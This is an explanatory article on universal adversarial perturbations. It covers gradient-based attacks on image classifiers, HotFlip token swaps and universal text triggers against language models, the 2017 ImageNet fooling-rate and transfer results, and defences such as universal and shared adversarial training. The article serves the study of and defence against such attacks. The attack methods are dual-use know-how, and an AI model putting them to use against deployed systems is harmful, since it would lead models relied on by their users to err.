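# Universal adversarial perturbations: from image classifiers to text tokens

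## Adversarial examples and what "universal" adds

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a neural network err on most of the inputs it is applied to. For an image classifier, the change is a faint pattern of pixel values. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image networks of the time. In 2019, other researchers found a text counterpart, short strings of words or word fragments that push a language model towards one output, whatever text they accompany. Researchers have since extended the image version to object detection and image segmentation, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which found no earlier test of universal attacks on driving systems that combine vision and language.

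Adversarial examples, the older and broader phenomenon, are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, though a person would still judge them as before. Several explanations exist for why a given input has such a weakness. It is harder to explain why thousands of different inputs would share the same one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) judged in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that the usual explanations of adversarial examples do not easily extend to this.

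### Classifiers, logits and boundaries

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three intensities per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. These numbers form a vector x in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. A classifier with L classes is a function f that maps x to L scores, one per class, called logits and written f₁(x) to f_L(x). The classifier's label for x is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This preserves their order, so it does not change the label.

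The logits for classes i and j are equal where the classifier's answer switches from one to the other. The points that satisfy fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0 make up the decision boundary between the two classes, a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The shortest path from an image to the boundary runs along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface, at the point where the path meets it.

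Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the output misses the right label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. Each training step computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation can also give the slope with respect to each pixel. These slopes form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, a vector of d numbers that give the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel brightened slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

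### Small changes and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a good classifier to be stable under tiny changes to an image, because such changes do not turn one object into another. To test this, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that they could add to an image x so that x + r was still a valid image but the network gave it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a perturbation that was hard to see.

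How much a change to an image reduces a classifier's accuracy depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of around 0.06 per pixel, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

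An attack may be targeted, when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, when any change of label will do. Either way "small" needs a measure, and two are common. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

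The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite order. If all 150,528 values shift by 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.01 and the ℓ2 norm is about 3.9. If a single value goes from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. Most people would notice the single bright dot before the uniform shift, although the dot has the smaller ℓ2 norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use norms because they are easy to compute and compare.

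In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why imperceptible changes can be enough. Suppose a score is w·x, with n weights of average magnitude m. Raising each pixel by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε regardless of the number of pixels, but the effect on the score grows with n. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore applied the same method to deep networks, using the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weights, and a single step was enough to fool a wide variety of models.

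Projected gradient descent is the many-step version, and later work leans on it heavily. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ),

which comes to three instructions:

1. Step: compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
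2. Project: wherever a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the operation Π.
3. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three upward steps. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The method is called descent even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss decreases its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss.

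### Text has no small steps

All of this assumes an input that can be changed by small amounts, which text cannot. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, describes this table as a matrix with one row per token. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the matrix has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each. A gradient with respect to those numbers exists, but whoever types the text can only choose among the rows, because most points between them do not correspond to any token.

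Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) met this difficulty in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, when they extended adversarial examples from images to film reviews. The gaps between tokens are also wide. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens, the ℓ∞ distance from a token to its nearest neighbour has a median of 0.106 and a minimum of 0.030. Even the minimum is 30 times the 0.001 that the study treats as a small perturbation.

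Attackers therefore swap whole tokens and use the gradient only to choose the swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each position in the text as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for the current token. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 at entry a and adds 1 at entry b, so the estimated rise in the loss is ∂L/∂b − ∂L/∂a. One backward pass through the network is enough to rank every possible swap. The estimate is rough because it extends a local slope across a long jump, but it avoids having to try all the swaps one by one.

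A single swap can also alter what the text means. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change a sentiment classifier's answer, so the change doesn't show that the classifier was fooled. When they allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, they could attack just 41 test sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right. Papernot and colleagues, who set no such condition, made their classifier get every training review wrong by changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71 words. In one case they replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent", which garbles the opening, but a reader can still tell that the review is negative. Universal triggers work on a similar principle, since the attacker attaches a few tokens to the original text without changing it.

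### One change for many inputs

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each input. The objective of Mądry and colleagues averages, over inputs x, the largest loss that any allowed change δ can cause. The maximum is inside the average, so δ may differ from one image to the next. A universal attack reverses the order and chooses a single v to maximize the average loss over all inputs. At the same size limit, this maximum can't exceed the value of the first objective, because an attacker who can tailor δ to each image could also use v every time. Experiments are needed to measure how close the two values are.

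The formal definition in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has two conditions. Let μ be a distribution of inputs, for instance natural photographs, and let k(x) be the classifier's label for x. A vector v is universal if

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from μ.

Here ξ bounds the size of v, and δ is now the share of inputs that may keep their label, not a change to an image. The probability on the left is the fooling rate, which counts changed labels, not errors. An image that the network had already misclassified therefore adds to the rate if its label changes, even to the correct one. For attacks that aim for one label t, Zhang and colleagues use a targeted fooling rate, the probability that k(x + v) = t.

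The word "universal" also has a second sense. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial examples "somewhat universal" because an example computed on one network often fools another, even one trained on different images. This property is called transfer, whereas universality here means that one perturbation works across many inputs to the same model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their perturbations as "doubly universal" because they had both properties to some extent.

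A perturbation can work across many images without transferring between networks, or transfer without working across images. Suppose two separate groups of pixels each reveal an image's class, and two classifiers each read only one group. A change confined to the first group might carry every image across the first classifier's boundary, but it would leave the second classifier's logits unchanged. Conversely, two nearly identical networks will share almost all their adversarial examples, even if each example works for only one photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues accordingly proposed a separate cause for each property. They argued that near-linear behaviour makes the direction of a change matter more than the starting image within one network, and that training for the same task gives different networks similar weights.

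### A straight boundary between two classes

The linear case shows universality at its plainest. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest change that takes x to it:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

This formula depends on the input only through the number f(x), which determines the perturbation's length and sign. The perturbation is parallel to w for every input.

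If w = (3, 4) and b = 0, then ‖w‖ = 5, and the vector v = (−0.9, −1.2) has length 1.5 and points directly opposite to w. Adding v to any input lowers its score by 7.5, and subtracting v raises it by 7.5.

| Point | Score | Score after adding v | Score after subtracting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| (1, −2) | −5 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −9.5 | 5.5 |

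This one direction fools all four points if the attacker can choose the sign for each. If the attacker must always add v, the two positive points change class, but the two negative ones only move deeper into their own. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) draw the same distinction between a universal direction and a universal vector in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, since with two balanced classes and a linear classifier, a fixed vector can fool at most half the inputs.

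In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a real example of this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted every pixel by 0.25, following the signs of the weights for one digit and the opposite signs for the other, and the error rate rose to 99%. The two digits needed opposite shifts because adding the same pattern to every image would have made one of them easier to classify.

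With more than two classes, the fooling rate is no longer limited to one half. Suppose v raises the logit of some class t by more than it raises any other. In a linear classifier, adding a long enough v moves every input into class t, so only the inputs that began there keep their label. With a thousand equally common classes, the fooling rate is then 99.9%. However, this argument does not show that a small v is enough.

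### Why deep networks were a surprise

The argument from the flat case does not hold for deep networks, because their decision boundaries are curved. Even for a single image, the DeepFool method has to treat the boundary as flat, step towards it, and recalculate because the slope has changed. There was even less reason to expect the shortest path across the boundary to point in the same direction for two different images, such as a whale and a coffee cup. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, which hardly suggests a shared direction. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, and predicted that perturbations would generalise across clean images. They were partly right, since a perturbation computed for one image does fool the network on some others, but on far fewer than a perturbation of the same length designed to be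 universal.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated how long a universal perturbation would need to be if the boundary's orientation near one photograph had nothing to do with its orientation near the next. Even the best one would need to be about as long as a random vector that reaches the boundary. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so if an image lies at distance ‖r‖ from the boundary, the vector must be about √d · ‖r‖ long to reach it. For most photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, that is roughly 20,000 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255 and images have an average length of about 50,000. The universal perturbations they built had a length of 2,000 and changed the labels of most images.

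## The 2017 ImageNet experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their attack on six ImageNet classifiers in 2017 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. For each network, they computed a single perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and added it to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which they had not used to compute it. The perturbation changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, but it changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the validation images, depending on the network.

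### Building the perturbation

The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through the 10,000 images one at a time. At each image x:

1. Compare the network's labels for x and x + v. If they differ, v already works on this image, so go on to the next.
2. If they are the same, find the smallest extra vector r that changes the label of x + v.
3. Add r to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit ξ, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.

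After each pass through the 10,000 images, the attacker measures the fooling rate on them and stops once it reaches a chosen target. Under an ℓ∞ limit, step 4 is the same projection as in projected gradient descent. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shortens v without changing its direction.

Step 2 uses DeepFool, the group's earlier attack on single images. With a thousand classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to cross. If i is the current label, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class j as

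|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖.

The numerator is the lead of class i over class j, and the denominator is how fast that lead shrinks when the image moves in the best direction. Suppose class A trails by 4 and gains 2 per unit of distance, while class B trails by 6 and gains 6. The boundary with A is then 2 away and the boundary with B is 1 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward B even though A has the higher logit. DeepFool recalculates these distances after each move until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that this greedy method may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close.

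Adding up such pushes can go wrong. Suppose v has two coordinates, the first image changes label once the first coordinate reaches 3, and the second image changes label once the second coordinate reaches 4. The attacker adds (3, 0) at the first image and (0, 4) at the second, which gives v = (3, 4), with length 5. If the limit is 5, v changes both labels. If the limit is 4, step 4 shortens v to (2.4, 3.2), which changes neither label, although (3, 0) alone would have changed one. Further passes do not help in this example. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

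The two images in the example need pushes in unrelated directions. If 10,000 photographs had also needed unrelated pushes, the size limit would have cancelled most of what the attacker added. The algorithm's success on ImageNet therefore implies that a push computed for one photograph tends to help fool the classifier on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the decision boundary's orientations near different images.

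Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the universal perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 10 or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, in both cases about 4% of the average norm of the validation images. A perturbation made for a single image can be much smaller. With DeepFool, they needed an average of only 0.27% of an image's ℓ2 norm to fool CaffeNet and 0.19% to fool GoogLeNet, two of the six networks. The universal perturbations were thus more than ten times as large. They call these perturbations "quasi-imperceptible", but they support this with sample images and did not test human viewers.

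The algorithm stops at the first universal perturbation that meets the target within the size limit and does not search for the smallest one. The experiment therefore shows that 4% is enough, but not how much smaller the perturbation could be.

### Fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report these fooling rates:

| Network | ℓ2 limit, validation images | ℓ∞ limit, validation images | ℓ∞ limit, the 10,000 images used to compute v |
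|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the perturbations had not simply adapted to the 10,000 images. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gap between those images and new ones is at most 2.4 percentage points.

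A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from a smaller set of 500 images, less than one per class, still changed the network's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. It therefore worked on many images from classes that were not in the set.

Later studies disagree about how much the number of images matters. Shafahi and colleagues, who used a different optimizer on the Inception-v3 network, found that their attack became much stronger once they had more images than classes. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of images made little difference on ResNet-50, where even 100 gave high fooling rates. The two groups used different networks and loss functions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

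Shafahi and colleagues also ran the original code on 5,000 images for ten passes. They measured accuracy rather than the fooling rate, because the fooling rate also rises when a wrong label becomes right. GoogLeNet's accuracy on validation images fell from 69.7% to 40.7%, and VGG-16's fell from 70.9% to 36.0%. Nearly all the images that were still classified correctly must have kept their labels, so the fooling rates cannot have been far above 59% and 64%, well below the 78.9% and 78.3% in the table. The original run used twice as many images and had no fixed number of passes, which may explain the gap. The rerun confirms that one perturbation can greatly reduce accuracy, but the exact rates seem to depend on how long the attacker keeps optimizing it.

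All six networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image, and their designs date from 2012 to 2015. CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet network that made deep learning popular in computer vision in 2012, had an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet. GoogLeNet's was 31.3%, and ResNet-152, the newest of the six, got almost a quarter of the images wrong. None of the six resembles the large encoders, trained on images paired with text, that many current systems use.

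Researchers have nevertheless kept using these networks to study universal perturbations. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. A newer optimizer raised the average fooling rate on these networks from 82.5% in 2017 to 95.9% at the same ℓ∞ limit. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) chose the same five because they are the usual test networks for attacks computed without photographs, and added four others.

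### Transfer between the six networks

Each perturbation also changed many labels on the other five networks. The next table, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives the fooling rates under the ℓ∞ limit. The rows show the network they used to compute the perturbation, and the columns show the network they tested it on.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
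|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

On average, a perturbation fooled its own network on 84% of images and each of the others on 52%. The VGG-19 perturbation transferred better than most, fooling every other network on more than 53% of images. The lowest rate was 39.2%, for the GoogLeNet perturbation on VGG-16. Any noise of this size would change some labels, but probably fewer. Random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed about 10% of CaffeNet's labels, though the comparison is rough because a perturbation that reaches the ℓ∞ limit at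 every pixel has an ℓ2 norm of almost 3,900.

The highest transfer rates, between 72% and 74%, were within two pairs of networks with similar designs, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F. This is consistent with similar networks sharing weaknesses. But similarity cannot fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions and transfer rates often are not. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%. Strength on the original network does not predict transfer either, since the perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the weakest on their own networks but transferred best.

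The table also does not show why the networks share a weakness. All six are convolutional, and all six learned the same thousand labels from the same collection of photographs. The cause might be the training data or the convolutional architecture, and separating the two would require networks that differ in only one of these respects.

### Dominant labels and different solutions

Although the attack is untargeted, the new labels were concentrated in certain classes rather than spread over all thousand. To see which labels GoogLeNet gave the perturbed images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if most images of class i were relabeled j. The graph had separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to a single class. The researchers call these classes dominant labels.

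They suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. They did not measure the regions, so this remains a conjecture. The pattern resembles the linear case with many classes, where a perturbation that raises one logit more than the others eventually moves every image into that class. GoogLeNet differs in that it has several such classes, and which one an image ends up in depends on its original class. Lee and colleagues note that dominant labels also appear when the attacker computes the perturbation from random noise rather than photographs, so they are not specific to the 2017 algorithm.

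Each network also has more than one universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports five for GoogLeNet, each computed with the images in a different order. The normalized inner product of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any two of the five perturbations it was at most 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of at least 84 degrees. The five still look alike. This is possible because shifting a fine texture by a few pixels can make it nearly perpendicular to the original without changing its look. A value of 0.1 is also well above the typical value for random vectors with 150,528 coordinates, about 0.003, so it does not mean that two perturbations are unrelated.

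### The first defence

The variety of universal perturbations makes it harder to train a network to resist them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this with VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of the ten, picked at random, to about half of the images. For each image they scaled the perturbation down to the smallest size that changed the label, because they had found that the network was then less likely to overfit.

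They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. It changed the network's labels for 76.2% of the validation images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. A second round of retraining, with ten new perturbations computed for the retrained network, raised the rate to 80.0%, and no further round brought it below 76.2%. The retraining also slightly increased the error rate on unaltered images.

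Computing a new perturbation was a demanding and fair test, since a real attacker could do the same. Reusing the original ten would only have shown whether VGG-F could cope with perturbations it had already seen. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, think the network probably overfits to the fixed set. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, noting that ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, keeps computing new perturbations as the network changes.

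In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) placed a second network in front of an unmodified classifier to clean the images. They reported success rates of up to 97.5% against perturbations that the second network had not been trained on. But Mummadi and colleagues objected that this defense relies on the attacker not knowing about the second network, and that a stronger attacker might fool both networks.

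### Training against perturbations that keep changing

The obvious remedy, recomputing the universal perturbation throughout training, was too slow. The original algorithm runs DeepFool many times to compute one perturbation, and Shafahi and colleagues measured 9,856 seconds for GoogLeNet. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) treats the problem as a game between a "conman" and a "classifier", in which the classifier trains against all the conman's perturbations so far, not just the latest. This still requires a growing collection of perturbations. When Mummadi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, each epoch took 3,840 seconds, compared with 3,118 for the 2017 defence and 189 for their own method.

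Their method, shared adversarial training, splits each training batch into small groups and uses projected gradient descent to find one perturbation per group, rather than computing a universal one. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the groups grow, each perturbation has to work on more images, so the attacker can do less damage and the training comes closer to the universal case. Groups of 64 worked best on CIFAR-10, and the 2017 defence did worse than every version they tried, including groups of one.

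Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the ℓ∞ size that a universal perturbation needs to make the network wrong on 75% of images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, shared training raised this size from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of accuracy on clean images. With a drop in accuracy of about five percentage points, the size rose to 25.6, which is large enough for the perturbations to be clearly visible.

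Shafahi and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call universal adversarial training. If w stands for the network's weights, the goal is

min over w, max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of the average loss on x + v.

The training method uses a single perturbation v throughout. For each batch of images, it first adjusts the weights to lower the loss with v added to the images, then moves v one step in the direction that raises the loss and clips it to the size limit. Neither step needs an inner loop, so training takes only about twice as long as usual. A faster version computes both updates from the same gradients and adds almost no time.

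Shafahi and colleagues attack trained networks in a similar way, with the weights held fixed, but they cap the loss on each image. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap an attacker could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about a single image. With it, the attacker has to raise the loss on many images. On GoogLeNet, this attack took 482 seconds, about a twentieth of the time the original attack took, and reduced accuracy to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for the original.

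Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether the perturbation in universal adversarial training, which is updated one step at a time, could keep up with the changing weights. The results suggest that it keeps up well enough. When Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations for an AlexNet trained this way, its accuracy under attack was 42.0%, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. The same training raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

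Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, noticed that a universal perturbation affects classes unequally. On one CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy for every class except birds. Dominant labels would produce this effect, because a perturbation that pushes images toward one class does not push that class's own images out of it. So they trained with a separate perturbation for each class, which made the perturbations more varied, and then tested the network with a single universal one.

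The table compares the three kinds of training. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the defence.

| Defence | Network and images | Clean images | Under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal training (Shafahi and colleagues) | AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.4% → 49.5% | 3.9% → 42.0% |
| Faster version (Shafahi and colleagues) | AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.4% → 48.4% | 3.9% → 28.3% |
| Class-wise training (Benz and colleagues) | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% → 94.9% | 20.2% → 94.8% |
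| Class-wise training (Benz and colleagues) | Wide ResNet, ten ImageNet classes | 97.6% → 91.0% | 49.6% → 90.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training (Benz and colleagues) | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% → 86.8% | 20.2% → 86.1% |

Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy under attack, which supports their description of it as almost immune. But both of their results in the table are for ten classes. On all thousand ImageNet classes, AlexNet lost about seven percentage points of accuracy on clean images and another seven and a half under attack.

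Ordinary adversarial training also gives strong protection, though it lowers accuracy on clean images more. A network that resists every perturbation of a given size also resists the universal ones. Weng and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with the full set of ImageNet classes. Universal perturbations from a range of methods changed between 71% and 98% of the labels on the undefended network, but only 8% to 14% after the strongest adversarial training they tried. However, they had computed the perturbations on the undefended network, so an attacker with access to the defended one would probably do better.

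Training that protects a network against universal perturbations can protect it less well against perturbations tailored to one image. Mummadi and colleagues showed this with a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph. Their attack made the network output the labels of one fixed street scene, whatever photograph it was given. A universal perturbation needed an ℓ∞ size of about 20 to do this to the undefended network, about 62 after ordinary adversarial training and about 112 after shared training. Shared training was the weaker defense against perturbations tailored to one photograph, which needed a size of only about 6, compared with about 11 after ordinary training.

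Mummadi and colleagues propose that shared training teaches the network to ignore added structure. It therefore helps less against an attacker who knows the photograph and can also weaken the edges already in it. An attacker who must choose one perturbation for all photographs does not know where the edges will be, and so can only add structure. As evidence, the researchers show pictures of both kinds of perturbation, in which the universal one contains stronger patterns from the target scene.

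More recent work has looked for defences that can repair a trained network with little additional training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that under a universal perturbation, activity in a network's later layers is concentrated in fewer units than usual. They retrained seven networks on images altered to produce the same concentration, using at most 5% of the original training data. The success rate of targeted attacks using universal perturbations, measured as the share of images given the attacker's chosen label, fell from 79.4% to 2.8% on average, while accuracy on clean images dropped by about two percentage points.

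Sun and colleagues also tried a version of the 2017 defence, adding ten fixed perturbations to half of the images. Accuracy under attack averaged 47.6%, compared with about 69% for their own method. But their main results appear to come from perturbations computed before the repair. That is an easier test than the 2017 one, in which the attackers computed a new perturbation for the retrained VGG-F.

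## Shared geometry of decision boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained their universal perturbations by the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. If the boundary near one photograph faces roughly the same way as the boundary near another, the same perturbation can push both photographs across it. They tested this idea on CaffeNet and then, with another co-author, developed it into two theorems, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones, in *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (ICLR 2018).

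### Measuring which way the boundary faces

For each of n validation images, the researchers computed r(x), the shortest perturbation that changes the label. This vector is normal to the boundary where it meets it, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. They scaled each r(x) to length 1 and used the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix N.

The singular values of N show how many different directions the columns occupy. The first corresponds to the direction along which the columns have the largest total squared component, the second to the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Since every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to n. With a linear classifier for two classes, all the normals are parallel, so the first singular value is √n (100 for 10,000 images) and the rest are zero. If the normals were all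 perpendicular, every singular value would be 1.

CaffeNet fell between these extremes. The singular values of N dropped much faster than those of a matrix with random columns, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

If the boundaries share this subspace, a random vector from it should fool the network more often than other random vectors do. The researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute N. The vector changed the label of nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole input space and 85% for the universal perturbation from their algorithm. A perturbation made for a single image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet image all did much worse than the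 universal perturbation at comparable lengths.

A rough calculation suggests that flat boundaries could account for the 38%. Most photographs are about 52 units from the boundary, since random noise has to be roughly 20,000 units long to cross it, about 388 times that distance. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in the subspace. If the normal to the boundary lay entirely within the subspace, the vector would reach the boundary whenever its component along the normal was at least 52 in the right direction, which happens about 40% of the time. Real normals lie partly outside the subspace, which lowers the figure, but a vector can also cross a more distant boundary, which raises it.

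In this calculation, a random vector can cross the nearest boundary for at most half the images, because it is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it. The algorithm does better partly because it chooses a direction within the subspace instead of drawing one at random. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore claimed only that the shared subspace "partly" explains universal perturbations.

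The subspace may also explain why 500 images were enough to compute a perturbation that worked on many unseen classes. An attacker needs only enough images to find the main shared directions, and there are far fewer of these than pixels.

### The theorem for flat boundaries

The follow-up theory first formalizes the model with flat decision boundaries. As in the two-class linear example, it considers a universal direction, so an image x counts as fooled if either x + v or x − v gets a new label. For simplicity, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues place every image at distance 1 from the boundary.

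The theorem has two conditions. The boundary near each image must be flat enough that a step with a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, changes the label for one of the two signs. There must also be a subspace S of m dimensions that contains nearly all of each normal, meaning that the part of r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. Then some vector v fools at least a share 1 − δ of the images, and its length is at most

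ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is about 2.718. The flatness has to hold out to the distance ρ.

The proof never constructs v. It considers a vector drawn at random from all those of length ρ in S:

1. For a given image, only the part of r(x) inside S matters, because v has no component outside S.
2. A random vector of length 1 in m dimensions has a component of at least δ/√(em) along any given direction, with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying this component by ρ and by 1 − ξ gives exactly 1, so v fools the image with at least that probability.
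3. The same is true of every image, so the share of images fooled, averaged over all possible draws of v, is at least 1 − δ.
4. At least one draw must do as well as the average, and that draw is the universal direction.

If m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, then ρ is about 82, so a vector 82 times as long as the distance to the boundary fools 80% of images. Random noise needs to be roughly √d times as long as that distance, which is 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Without a low-dimensional subspace, m = d and the theorem gives a ρ of about 3,200, which is 39 times the value for the 100-dimensional subspace.

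Even so, a length of 82 is too long to explain the ImageNet results. At 52 units per photograph, it comes to about 4,200, twice the length of the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built. The figure of 100 dimensions may also be too low. In a linear classifier with L classes, the boundary between classes i and j has the normal wᵢ − wⱼ, and all such normals span L − 1 dimensions. With a thousand classes, ρ rises to 261, or more than 13,000 on the ImageNet scale. The researchers found that the normals of deep networks typically take up more dimensions than there are classes, and concluded that the flat model explains only part of the vulnerability.

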